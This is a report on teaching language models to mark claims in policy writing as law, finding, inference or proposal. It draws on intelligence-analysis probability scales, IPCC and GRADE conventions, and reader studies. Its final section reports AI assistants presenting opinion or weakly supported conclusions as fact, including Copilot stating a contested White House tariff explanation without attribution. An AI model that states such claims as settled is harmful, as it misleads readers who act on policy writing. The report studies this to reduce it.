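# Training Language Models to Mark the Epistemic Status of Claims in Policy and Governance Writing

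## What does it mean to mark the epistemic status of a claim?

The epistemic status of a claim is the kind of support it has and how strong that support is. Marking that status means telling the reader about this support through a label, careful wording or a named source. For example, "Exporters need a licence" and "Exporters will lose sales" have similar grammar, but a reader can look up the first in the regulations, while the second is a forecast.

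Marking matters most in writing that mixes many kinds of claim, as policy papers do. A paper on regulating artificial intelligence usually states the law, reports what researchers have measured, draws conclusions and makes recommendations, often within one paragraph. Its readers may act on it without checking each sentence. Analysts can now have a language model draft such a paper, which raises the questions of whether the model distinguishes these kinds of claim and whether developers can train it to mark each kind for the reader.

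A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. Developers build one in stages, which the appendix to *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) describes. Pre-training on a very large body of text gives the model broad but unspecific abilities. In fine-tuning, developers train it further on thousands to millions of labelled examples of the behaviour they want. In reinforcement learning, the model writes a response, a scoring system rates it, and the training procedure adjusts the model to produce more responses that score well.

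Two other terms concern where a model's facts come from. Retrieval means fetching documents when a question comes in and adding them to the text the model works from. Hallucination is fluent output that is false or unsupported, such as a citation to a nonexistent court case. Training can discourage hallucination. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a proposal to give low scores to answers about subjects unfamiliar to the model.

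### Type, confidence and provenance

Nearly every claim in a policy paper falls under one of four claim types:

- **Established law**: a rule that binds in a named jurisdiction on a stated date.
- **Empirical finding**: a result that a cited study, dataset or record reports.
- **Inference**: a conclusion the writer draws that no cited source states, forecasts included.
- **Proposal**: a statement of what should be done or become law, including bills and drafts.

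Confidence is how good the evidence and reasoning behind a judgement are. It is separate from the type of claim, such as inference or empirical finding, and from likelihood, which is how probable the claimed event or state of affairs is. Calibration is whether a writer's stated confidence matches how often the claims prove right. An economist may be almost sure that a new tariff will raise prices, but the claim is still an inference until someone has measured the prices. A study with eleven participants reports an empirical finding, even though that finding deserves very little confidence.

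A claim also has a provenance, which may be a named source, the model's training, or the model's own reasoning. Suppose someone asks a model in December 2026 whether a company needs a licence to export a certain chip. The model might answer from a regulation it has just retrieved, from text it absorbed in training before the regulation existed, or by reasoning from similar older rules. The answer could be worded identically in all three cases, and in each it would be a claim about established law, but only the retrieved regulation gives the reader a source to check. A single scale from "certain" to "doubtful" can't record these differences, so it helps to mark type, confidence and provenance separately.

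### Earlier practice among human writers

Bloggers developed a rough version of such marks for their own use. In *Epistemic State*, muflax explained that some old texts no longer matched the author's views but seemed wrong to throw away, and that without an annotation readers might assume the author still stood by them. The essayist Gwern adopted the idea as "belief tags". Issa Rice took it from Gwern and used a tag for emotional writing, warning that such pages were probably especially unreliable.

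Rationalist bloggers, a loose community interested in reasoning and its errors, turned the custom into a line beginning "Epistemic status:" at the top of a post. Krycho, in *Epistemic Status*, promised one for any post that could sound confident when it only explored an idea. Zuegel (2018), in *Epistemic statuses are lazy, and that is a good thing*, used one line for confidence and another for effort, and admitted starting the habit as a hack for publishing half-baked thoughts.

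The custom had two problems that bear on any attempt to teach it to a machine. The first was that writers could put anything they liked in the line. *Epistemic status*, an explainer on the effective altruism movement's discussion site, collects real examples, including one that reads "Divine revelation". On LessWrong, the best-known rationalist forum, the post *Feature idea epistemic status* complained that the notes mostly let authors show "how witty and subversive" they were, when the original hope had been a standard vocabulary for comparing confidence. The second problem was that the line sat at the top of the post, away from the claims it qualified. The explainer warns that readers often accept a post's conclusions despite the disclaimer, and that the disclaimer can leave the author feeling that they have included enough caveats. It advises repeating the uncertainty in the body, at the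 claim itself.

*Reasoning Transparency*, a guide that Luke Muehlhauser wrote for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy in 2017, asks writers to indicate how confident they are in each major claim and, separately, what support they have for it. That support can range from careful examination of studies the writer feels qualified to assess, through shallow skimming, to a vague impression from conversations or a source the writer can no longer remember. One of Muehlhauser's model phrasings is "Supposedly (I haven't checked)", which he notes would rarely appear in a scientific paper. His extreme example of this transparency is a charity review with 125 endnotes, which he thinks is more work than most analysts should take on.

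Muehlhauser's list describes how a writer came to believe something. It has no separate categories for what is law or for what the writer wants done, and readers of policy writing most need those distinctions.

### A worked example

*Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines "open-weight" models as those that anyone can download and run, because their trained weights, the numbers that make up the model, are public. Closed models are available only through their developer's service. Since late 2026 the United States has restricted both the sale of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies and those companies' use of such chips in data centres abroad. Suppose an analyst, writing in early December 2026, drafts the following passage about these restrictions.

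> Since 19 November 2026, US law has required a licence to export advanced AI chips if the exporter knows that they will go into a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies headquartered in China, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). *(Established law.)*
>
> Some members of Congress want to go further: under one bill, the Chip Security Act, companies would have to keep track of where their advanced AI chips go, as a guard against smuggling, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). *(Proposal.)*
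>
> On 3 December the leading open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the closed models on public offer, as Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated. *(Empirical finding.)*
>
> Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, usually brings out a major model every six months, and expects that the wait could grow to a year or more if it can no longer use computing power abroad, according to unnamed people in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). *(Empirical finding, about what Moonshot expects.)*
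>
> The rule will probably widen the gap between Chinese and American models, though the evidence for this is thin. *(Inference.)*

The label on the licence requirement is justified because the sentence names a jurisdiction and a date. Confidence can be high because the text of the rule is public, in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls. A stricter analyst would cite that document directly instead of a law firm's summary of it.

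The Chip Security Act is a bill, and its existence and contents are a matter of record, but the duty to track chips that it proposes binds nobody. The label "proposal" applies to that duty, because a hurried reader could mistake it for law. A complete label would also give the stage the bill has reached.

Raschka's figure comes from taking an open-weight model's score on an index that combines many tests and finding the first day a publicly available closed model had reached that score. The arithmetic is easy to trust, but the choice of measure is open to doubt. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), using data on the length of tasks models can complete, put the gap between open and closed models at about 4.4 months. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

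The Moonshot sentence makes the same type of claim with much weaker support. It relies on anonymous sources describing a company's private expectation, which is itself conditional.

The conclusion in the last sentence of the passage is the analyst's own, since none of the sources states it. "Probably" expresses likelihood, and "the evidence for this is thin" expresses confidence. The evidence is thin because Raschka compares open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, and the Moonshot report concerns one company under one condition. The analyst could instead have cited the forecast in the headline of Ahmed (2026), *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, that the lag could be up to nine months. That would change the claim's provenance from the analyst's reasoning to a named source, but the future would be just as uncertain.

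Here is the same passage after an editor in search of brevity has taken out the labels, the sources and the hedges.

> Exporters need a licence to send advanced AI chips to data centres that serve Chinese companies, and must track the chips to prevent smuggling. Chinese models are three months behind American ones. Moonshot's release cycle is doubling to a year. The rule is widening the gap.

It reads better, but it would leave a reader with several false beliefs. The reader would think that chip tracking is already compulsory, and that the rule covers any data centre with Chinese customers, although Morrison Foerster give a threshold of computing power below which this control does not apply. The reader would also think that somebody has measured Chinese models against American ones. On Raschka's measure, the leading American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind the closed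 frontier, so the Chinese leader was about three months ahead among open models. Finally, the reader would think that Moonshot has already slowed down and that the gap has been observed to widen.

Some figures could even seem to support that last error. Raschka put Kimi's lag at 64 days when its weights came out on 4 November and at 93 days on 3 December, and the chip rule took effect between those dates. The whole increase is the 29 days that passed between them, because an open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better one comes out. A writer could easily miss this and report that the lag grew by almost half around the time the rule took effect.

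Each of these is an example of overstated status, in which a claim is marked or worded as more settled than its support allows. Understated status is the reverse error, such as writing that "some lawyers believe exporters may need a licence" when the requirement is in force.

Human writers also drop epistemic marks. According to The Business Times, the developer Z.AI was late with its model GLM-5.5 partly because of American companies' safeguards against copying, and the new chip rule "could" push the launch into 2027. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) opens by stating that the new rules, together with the safeguards, "are delaying" such releases. In the first paragraph of *US Chip Curbs Are Stalling China's Next AI Models*, Faisal (2026) wrote that Moonshot "now expects its development cycles to double", without the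 condition about losing overseas computing. A language model that retrieves either article, but not The Business Times, can report its source faithfully and still mislead because the mark is already missing.

### Where the types blur

The chip rule is an interim final rule, so the agency put it into force at once and is taking public comments afterwards, until 19 January 2027. It is established law, but it may change. It is hard to say how much weight to put on "interim", because recent interim final rules have fared differently. The same agency published another one on chips, the AI Diffusion Rule, in January 2025. Four months later, the agency told its officials not to enforce that rule, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) recounts. The rule remained unenforced until the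 November 2026 rule formally rescinded it. Yet a licence requirement from an interim final rule of November 2023 was still fully in force in mid-2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement pause has limits*. The label "established law" therefore needs a date, and sometimes a note on enforcement.

The date also matters because a claim's wording can become outdated. In *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, Johnson (2026) wrote on 16 November that the rule "would" place more scrutiny on chip sales, which was correct for three days.

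Official legal documents also contain much that is not law. The chip rule's opening summary includes a forecast that the restrictions "will undermine the ability" of certain foreign companies to train advanced models. The agency also justifies licences for five more countries by citing an "unacceptable risk of diversion", and how much risk is acceptable is a value judgement. Morrison Foerster says the document also makes "significant but contestable assertions" about whether some earlier data-centre arrangements were legal. A model that labels sentences by the document they come from would mark all of these as established law, when only the operative provisions should be marked that way.

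Reported forecasts cause a different confusion. "Moonshot expects a delay" is true if people at Moonshot expect one, even if the delay never comes. The label in the worked example therefore needed the qualifier "about what Moonshot expects". Without it, a prediction would look like a finding just because a newspaper had printed it.

A single word can also express two different claims. "The rule is effective" can mean that the rule is in force, which is a point of law, or that it works. To claim that it works, the writer needs some evidence of what the rule changed, and must also decide which changes count as success and what drawbacks are acceptable in exchange. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), gives the rule's aim, which is to stop companies from getting around existing restrictions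 by renting computing power in third countries. That aim is not evidence that the rule is in force or that it works.

### Can fact, interpretation and value be separated at all?

A sceptic could take these cases as proof that the whole scheme is naive. Raschka's 93 days looks like plain fact, but somebody chose which tests go into the index, and Raschka chose to count only models open to the public. The "significant" computing power in the rule has become a precise number, but that number reflects an official's judgement of how much is too much. If every measurement involves interpretation and values influence what gets measured, then the label "empirical finding" wrongly implies that a claim is free of both.

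The premise seems right, but the scheme can still work because labels don't need to sort sentences into pure kinds. Muehlhauser's guide starts from the question a reader brings to any analysis: "How should I update my view in response to this?" To help answer it, a label only needs to guide what the reader checks next.

| Claim type | What the reader checks next | In the chip passage |
|---|---|---|
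| Established law | The text of the rule, its date and whether anyone enforces it | Is the licence requirement still in force? |
| Empirical finding | The source, and how it arrived at the result | What did Raschka compare with what? |
| Inference | The steps from the evidence to the conclusion | Does a delay at Moonshot imply a wider national gap? |
| Proposal | Who would have to adopt it, and whether it is a good idea | Has Congress passed the Chip Security Act? |

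A writer should usually split a sentence that needs more than one of these checks. For example, "The rule is effective" can become one statement about when the rule took effect, another about what has changed since, and a third about whether the change was worthwhile. If splitting would make the prose unreadable, the writer can label the part the argument depends on.

This reply only partly answers the worry. A reader who sees "empirical finding" may feel no need to ask how Raschka built the comparison, and then the label has done harm. The reply also depends on careful people mostly choosing the same label for the same sentence. They surely would for the licence requirement, but this is much less clear for "unacceptable risk of diversion". A model can hardly learn a distinction on which its human teachers disagree.

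## How do intelligence analysts and scientific assessors mark what they know?

Intelligence analysts have long known that they can agree on a sentence and still disagree about its meaning. Sherman Kent gives an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In March 1951, American analysts sent senior officials an estimate of the risk of a Soviet-bloc invasion of Yugoslavia, which they concluded "should be considered a serious possibility" that year. The chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff asked Kent what odds the phrase stood for. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, which startled the chairman, who had thought it meant much lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board that had approved the wording. The lowest answer was 20 to 80 and the highest was 80 to 20.

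The disagreement on the board worried him more than the chairman's misreading. This was the office's twenty-ninth estimate, and he began to wonder in how many of the earlier ones the board had only appeared to agree.

### Kent's table of odds

Kent began by separating three kinds of statement in an officer's briefing on an aerial photograph. The first is that there is a new airfield at a certain spot, with a runway of 10,000 feet, which is about as close to plain fact as intelligence gets. The second is that it is "almost certainly" a military airfield. This is a judgement about something knowable that the officer doesn't know for sure, and the evidence makes it perhaps 90% certain. The third is that the other country will probably lengthen the runways. This judgement has almost no evidence behind it, and the answer may be unknowable because that country may not have decided yet.

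The airfield's existence is an empirical finding, and both judgements are inferences. Labelling them only "inference" hides the fact that better photographs could settle whether the airfield is military, but no photograph could settle what a government has yet to decide. In Britain, Omand (2010) similarly advised in *Why don't they listen* that judgements about "mysteries" be kept separate from judgements about "secrets".

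With Max Foster, a lawyer on the board, Kent then tried to fix the vocabulary. They started with eleven phrases and attached odds to each, but soon saw that the distinctions were much finer than the evidence could bear. So they began again from the numbers and kept five levels:

- almost certain: 93%, give or take about 6 points
- probable: 75%, give or take about 12
- chances about even: 50%, give or take about 10
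- probably not: 30%, give or take about 10
- almost certainly not: 7%, give or take about 5

They reserved "possible" for important matters on which an analyst couldn't give any odds, and they allowed no modifiers, which ruled out "serious possibility", "distinct possibility" and similar phrases. Even the system's own author applied it inconsistently. The table puts "probably not" at about 30% and treats "unlikely" as a synonym, but a note beside it defines "unlikely" as about one chance in four.

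The office never adopted the table. Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the "poets", thought it gave language a bogus precision. They also argued, and Kent agreed with regret, that many readers are poets too and will miss an exact meaning however carefully the writer encodes it. Synonyms that were not in the table also kept appearing. One of them, "we believe", seems to have come from the CIA's director, so nobody was going to object to it. Wark's companion survey, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on what "probable" meant and much disagreement about most other terms.

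Kent describes how his office tried to keep warnings attached to the claims they qualified. It once had to produce tables showing how a foreign power might divide a stockpile it did not yet have among weapons that did not yet exist. The text included the proper warnings, but the tables could be separated from it, so the analysts also printed a red warning across the tables that they rested on assumptions and should not be used without the cautionary passages.

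### The American directive

American agencies eventually got a compulsory vocabulary. Congress passed a law on the quality of analysis after commissions examined the attacks of 11 September 2001 and the intelligence on weapons of mass destruction (Belfer Center, 2024). The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, then turned that law into rules. The current version is *Analytic Standards* (ODNI, 2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203.

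One of its standards, which resembles claim-type marking, requires analysts to clearly distinguish the intelligence information they used from their assumptions and judgements. An assumption is a supposition that frames or supports an argument. A judgement is a conclusion based on information, analysis and assumptions. When an argument depends on an assumption, the analyst should state it, explain what follows if it is wrong and, where appropriate, identify signs that would change the judgement.

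The forecast that the US chip rule will widen the gap between Chinese and American models depends on an unstated assumption, that Chinese developers can't replace the foreign computing power they lose. Raschka's measurement of the gap is information and the forecast is a judgement, but the four claim types have no separate category for the assumption. An analyst would have to label it an inference, although nobody inferred it from anything.

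For likelihood, analysts must choose from one of two rows of terms:

| Range | Terms in one row | Terms in the other row |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain | nearly certain |

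The scale runs from 1% to 99%, so it has no term for certainty. Neighbouring bands share an endpoint, so a 20% chance is both "very unlikely" and "unlikely". An analyst who mixes terms from different rows must add a note explaining that the terms express the same assessment.

The directive is much less specific about confidence. It doesn't define any confidence levels, although summaries often attribute three to it: high, moderate and low. It mentions "high confidence" only as an example, and lists what an analyst's confidence may rest on: the logic and evidence, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. The three levels come from notes that accompanied National Intelligence Estimates, the agencies' most authoritative joint papers. According to the National Intelligence University, the 2007 version of the directive also required confidence levels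 without defining them, and agencies then used them inconsistently and didn't clearly separate them from likelihood.

In the 2007 estimate on Iran, analysts judged "with high confidence" that Tehran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. Readers learned how solid the basis for that judgement was but had to guess the probability. Wheaton, in *Looking at the Fine Print*, used an Iran estimate to argue for a shared, standardised vocabulary.

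The directive bars analysts from stating a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence. "We have high confidence that an attack is likely" breaks this rule, because a reader can easily take "high confidence" as a boost to "likely". The chip forecast, which joins "probably" to a remark that the evidence is "thin", complies only because "thin" is not a formal confidence level. A careful editor would still split it: "The rule will probably widen the gap. We have low confidence in this judgement because one source compares different groups of models and the other concerns a single company."

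Under another standard, which concerns understated status, analysts should not avoid difficult judgements just to reduce the risk of being wrong. This rule has to be explicit because an analyst could otherwise satisfy most of the other standards by marking everything as uncertain.

ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, to reorganise the office that hears complaints about analysis and to require annual training. Neither amendment concerned the probability table. ODNI's public list, *Intelligence Community Directives*, still included the directive in April 2026, under a notice that all such policies were under review for compliance with "Executive direction".

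### The British yardstick and the Admiralty code

British Defence Intelligence developed a similar scale in the early 2000s, according to the UK government, and the country's intelligence assessment bodies now use an updated form. The scale includes a term that Kent would have rejected, "realistic possibility", which meant 25–50% in the version Omand presented in 2010. The later Probability Yardstick narrowed it to between 40% and just under 50%. A reader who applies today's chart to an old assessment will therefore take some of its warnings as stronger than the analysts intended.

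The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) pairs the yardstick with a separate framework, the Analytical Confidence Ratings, so British analysts also treat likelihood and confidence separately. The UK government's *PHIA Common Analytical Standards* ask analysts to separate judgements that rely on available information from those that rely only on assumptions. This distinction differs slightly from the American directive's and may be more useful for policy writing, because it divides the large class of inferences into those with some evidence behind them and those with none.

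Analysts use an older convention, the Admiralty code, to grade a raw report before anyone draws a conclusion from it. A letter from A to F rates the reliability of the source, and a number from 1 to 6 rates the information. Kent lists the meanings of the numbers in order: confirmed by other independent or reliable sources, probably true, possibly true, doubtful, probably false, and cannot be judged. The two ratings are separate because a reliable source can pass on a false story, and an unreliable one can be right. An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a rating, which is different from a low rating and has no equivalent in the probability scales.

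The code would suit the report on Moonshot's plans, since a reliable newspaper may print information that nobody else has confirmed. In practice people find it hard to keep the two ratings apart. *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production* (Irwin and Mandel, 2019) reviews studies in which people tended to give information much the same rating as its source, as if there were only one scale.

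### Climate assessments

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, also uses two scales. Its guidance note for authors (Mastrandrea et al., 2010) sets out the method. A team first describes the evidence as limited, medium or robust, and the agreement as low, medium or high. It then uses both descriptions to choose one of five levels of confidence, from very low to very high. Robust evidence with high agreement gives the most confidence, but the note has no formula for the cases in between, so the team must use its judgement.

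If the authors can also put a probability on the finding, they choose a term from a likelihood scale. Its bands are nested. "Likely" means 66–100%, so it includes everything that is "very likely" (90–100%) or "virtually certain" (99–100%). The same words have quite different ranges elsewhere:

| Term | Kent's table, 1964 | US directive | UK yardstick | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| unlikely | 20–40% | 20–45% | 25–35% | 0–33% |
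| likely | 63–87% | 55–80% | 55–75% | 66–100% |
| very likely or highly likely | 87–99% | 80–95% | 80–90% | 90–100% |
| almost certain or virtually certain | 87–99% | 95–99% | 95–100% | 99–100% |

A 60% chance is "likely" in an American or British intelligence assessment but not in a climate report. Anyone quoting both in a policy paper needs to translate one scale into the other, or at least include the numbers.

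The IPCC doesn't follow the American rule against combining a likelihood and a confidence level in one sentence. A sentence in its 2021 report on the physical science calls it "virtually certain" that hot extremes have become more frequent and intense across most land regions, and expresses "high confidence" that human influence is the main cause. A hurried reader could easily miss that the first mark applies to an observed trend and the second to its explanation.

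The guidance also lets authors drop the marks when the evidence is overwhelming. The 2021 report does so when it states as "unequivocal" that humans have warmed the planet. Readers can therefore take a missing mark to mean that the evidence is overwhelming, provided that the authors have marked all their other claims.

### Medicine separates evidence from advice

Neither intelligence analysts nor IPCC authors are supposed to recommend policies, so they have had little need to mark recommendations. Medical guideline panels routinely recommend treatments, and many of them use GRADE, a system that an international working group began to develop in 2000.

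A GRADE panel rates the certainty of the evidence as high, moderate, low or very low for each outcome that matters to patients. Evidence from randomised trials starts at high, and evidence from observational studies usually starts at low. The panel lowers the rating for flaws in the studies, conflicting results, indirect evidence (for example, from a different group of patients), imprecise estimates, or signs that unfavourable studies went unpublished. It can also raise the rating, for instance when the effect is very large.

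The panel also rates its recommendation as strong or weak. The rating depends on the certainty of the evidence, but also on the balance of benefits and harms, what patients value, and cost. The panel writes "we recommend" for strong recommendations and "we suggest" for weak ones.

The strength of a recommendation can properly differ from the strength of the evidence for it. In 2007 the World Health Organization strongly recommended the drug oseltamivir for patients with H5N1 bird flu, although the evidence was very weak and came largely from ordinary influenza. The disease killed most of the people known to have caught it, and doctors had little else to offer. Similarly, a policy analyst could write that the evidence for a safety measure is poor but that governments should adopt it anyway, and readers would see that the case for it depends on the stakes.

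Making strong recommendations on weak evidence can also become a habit. *World Health Organization recommendations are often strong based on low confidence in effect estimates* (Alexander et al., 2014) examined 456 recommendations in guidelines that used GRADE. Of the 289 strong recommendations, 160 rested on evidence of low or very low certainty. Some of these were surely justified, as with bird flu. They could be counted because GRADE marks the strength of a recommendation separately from the certainty of its evidence.

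GRADE is the best existing model for separating findings from proposals, but it covers only proposals that the writers make themselves and have weighed against evidence, not other people's proposals, such as a bill in Congress.

### Do readers take the intended meaning?

Kent's experiment was an informal poll of his colleagues. Psychologists have since run formal experiments, and the results suggest that words alone do not convey probability reliably.

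Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers sentences from an IPCC report and asked what probability each one conveyed. People took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the IPCC intended and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one, so their answers were too close to 50%. The answers also varied with people's politics and their views on climate change. Participants who saw numbers inside the sentences came closer to the intended meaning than those who could consult the IPCC's table of meanings. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014) repeated the test with more than 10,000 people in 24 countries and 17 languages, and again found that answers were too close to 50% and that numbers in the sentences helped.

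*Verbal probabilities* (Wintle et al., 2019) tested the terms of the American directive on 924 people. Without guidance, readers' interpretations matched the official ranges 32% of the time. When the text gave the range in brackets after the term, they matched 66% of the time. Neither a link to the full table nor a note that appeared when readers hovered over the term made much difference. So a glossary at the back of a policy paper probably helps readers very little, and the same may be true of a key to claim-type labels.

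Adding words to a number may not help. In *Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities*, Mandel and Irwin (2021) compared words, numbers and a combination of the two in an experiment with 1,202 people. Numbers alone and the combination both did better than words alone, but the combination did no better than numbers alone.

These experiments all concern likelihood, and the evidence on confidence is thinner and more worrying. In *Communicating uncertainty in national security intelligence*, Irwin and Mandel (2023) ran two experiments with 481 and 624 participants, including 41 intelligence analysts in the first. Changing the stated confidence from low to high mostly moved people's estimates, whereas if likelihood and confidence are separate, it should have narrowed the range around the same estimate. Both analysts and lay people made this mistake. About a quarter of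 the analysts, and over half of the others, also gave incoherent numbers for "likely" and "unlikely" when asked for a best estimate and its bounds at different points in the session.

Forty-one analysts are a small sample, but if professionals who work with the distinction merge the two scales, a rule against putting both in one sentence is unlikely to help readers of policy papers keep them apart. It may work better to say what the confidence consists of. Friedman and Zeckhauser (2018), in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making*, split it into the reliability of the evidence, the range of views that reasonable people hold, and how far new information might change the judgement. In a survey experiment, each of these had a distinct effect on how national security professionals evaluated a risky decision. An official who reads "one more report could change this" has a reason to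 wait that "moderate confidence" doesn't provide.

These experiments mostly measured how people read short statements. None tested a long document with dozens of marks, and none tested marks for law or proposals.

### Words or numbers

Intelligence agencies still prefer words, even if readers understand numbers better. The usual reason, given by the UK government, is that most intelligence judgements don't rest on quantitative data, so a figure such as 55% would look more precise than it is. The yardstick's ranges are a compromise, and they also discourage empty formulas such as "if X were to occur then Y might happen". In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with percentages in two of its main product lines, but the 2015 directive still gives analysts a list of words.

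Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2018) tested the worry about false precision in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* by rounding 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical forecasting tournament into coarser categories, including the directive's seven bands. The rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, so the extra detail was not just noise.

Numerical probabilities may also change how people behave. In survey experiments with national security professionals, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, found that those who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more interested in gathering further information, contrary to the fear that numbers make officials reckless. But when the professionals had to estimate probabilities themselves, giving numbers made them more overconfident,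 especially those who were poor at estimating.

Putting numbers behind the wording of forecasts also lets an organisation check whether its analysts are overconfident or underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated on the whole, and their main error was underconfidence.

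Dhami and Mandel (2021, *Words or Numbers?*) conclude that agencies should switch to numbers, because training can reduce the drawbacks of numbers, while vagueness is inherent in words. They seem right about forecasts of well-defined events. But the tournament questions all had a deadline and an agreed way of deciding the answer, and many forecasts in policy papers have neither. "There is a 70% chance that the rule will widen the gap" is no more testable than "the rule will probably widen the gap" until the writer names a measure and a date, such as the Chinese leader's lag on Raschka's index on 1 June 2027.

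A percentage would also be the wrong mark for most of the other claims. An analyst who isn't sure whether a licence requirement is in force should look it up, and a recommendation doesn't have a probability of being true.

### Rules for analysis that AI has drafted

The main American directive on analysis doesn't mention AI. A section of the intelligence authorisation bill for fiscal year 2024 would have required a briefing to Congress on whether the directives gave analysts enough guidance on using and disclosing AI tools. The section is now defunct, according to AGORA's *Intelligence Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024, Sec. 909*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies.

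ODNI has since addressed AI in other documents. Federal News Network reported that ODNI signed a standard on 2 December 2024 for how agencies cite open and commercial sources. According to MeriTalk, the standard also covers citing AI-generated reports and services. ODNI's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a general directive issued the following month, requires agencies to tell recipients, for example through a watermark, when the agencies' own AI has produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Where relevant, agencies must design and use AI so that staff can meet the existing analytic standards. Staff remain responsible for the analysis and must be able to challenge or reject the AI's recommendations.

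The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite and aerial imagery, already labels machine-generated products. Its director explained in Breaking Defense's *'No human hands'* that the agency uses a template marked "machine-generated GEOINT" (geospatial intelligence). The template also shows which steps were automatic, such as interpreting the image or sending out the result.

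The CIA's deputy director said in April 2026 that the agency had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time, according to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026). Planned tools will help draft key judgements and "compare drafts against tradecraft standards", so a model may soon check analysts' probability terms as well as choose its own.

These measures mark provenance, usually for a whole product. A reader learns that a machine helped write the report but not which sentences came from a retrieved document and which the model inferred. An article in The Cipher Brief argues that the standards should also cover the data that went into an AI system, the prompts and the reasons for choosing the model. That would help an auditor reconstruct how a report was produced, but readers would still need to know what supports each sentence.

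### What a model could take over

The vocabulary would be easy to teach a language model because it is a fixed list of terms with printed ranges. A program can check whether a draft uses a term outside the list or puts a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. But these checks would pass a draft that calls every forecast "likely (55–80%)", because they don't test whether the model's probability words match what it knows.

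Separating information, assumptions and judgements is more valuable and harder to check, because someone has to compare each sentence with its sources. Kesselman (2008), in *Verbal probability expressions in national intelligence estimates*, studied 50 words in the key judgements of American estimates since the 1950s. "Will" was by far the most common, with more than 700 uses. Some of these may have come with a "probably", but "will" on its own presents a forecast as a fact, and a model trained on expert writing may pick up this habit.

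The intelligence and climate scales lack a mark for established law. Under the American directive, the licence requirement for chips would count as information, alongside a satellite image or an intercepted message. The duty to track chips under the Chip Security Act would be harder to classify. An analyst might write that Congress is "likely" to pass the bill, but the reader would have to infer that the duty binds nobody yet. Assessors could use GRADE to show how strongly they recommend chip tracking, but not whether it is compulsory. A marking scheme for policy papers would need to add legal status.

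Confidence is the hardest part to transfer to a language model. In the American directive it depends partly on the analyst's own understanding of the topic, and in the IPCC's scheme on a discussion among authors who have read the literature. Kent wanted the key judgement in an estimate to be "unmistakably ours". When a model drafts "we have moderate confidence", nobody has yet formed that judgement, so the analyst who signs the paper has to form it before leaving the sentence in.

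## How often do AI systems present opinion or weak evidence as fact?

Estimates of how often AI systems present opinion or weak evidence as fact vary widely, mostly because researchers have counted different things. Journalists who rated short AI answers about the news found a significant problem separating opinion from fact in 6% of them. Computer scientists compared the main conclusions of long AI-written reports with the documents those reports cited, and judged between about a quarter and nine-tenths of the conclusions to be materially overstated, depending on the system. The journalists counted whole answers, while the computer scientists counted single conclusions. Neither group studied policy drafting, so it would be a mistake to average the figures or to pick one as the true rate.

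### Journalists' ratings of news answers

The 6% comes from *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study run by the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, with the BBC. In May and June 2025, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries put 30 questions about current affairs to the free versions of four assistants: ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists then rated 2,709 answers for accuracy, sourcing, context, added slant, and clear separation of opinion from fact. They rated each point as having no issues, some issues or significant issues. They didn't know which assistant had written which answer, according to DW, a German broadcaster that took part.

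The journalists found at least one significant issue in 45% of the answers. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and missing context at 14%. The four assistants confused opinion with fact less often, each at a rate between 6% and 8%.

One of the questions was how Donald Trump had calculated the tariffs he announced in 2025. Copilot's response to Radio-Canada was that the United States was imposing tariffs equivalent to those of its trading partners, after allowing for things like subsidies, taxes and restrictive regulations. This was the White House's explanation, which several economists had refuted, but Copilot presented it as fact. "The White House says that the tariffs match those of US trading partners" is an empirical finding about what the White House says. Without the attribution, it becomes a claim about the tariffs themselves, which a White House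 statement can't establish.

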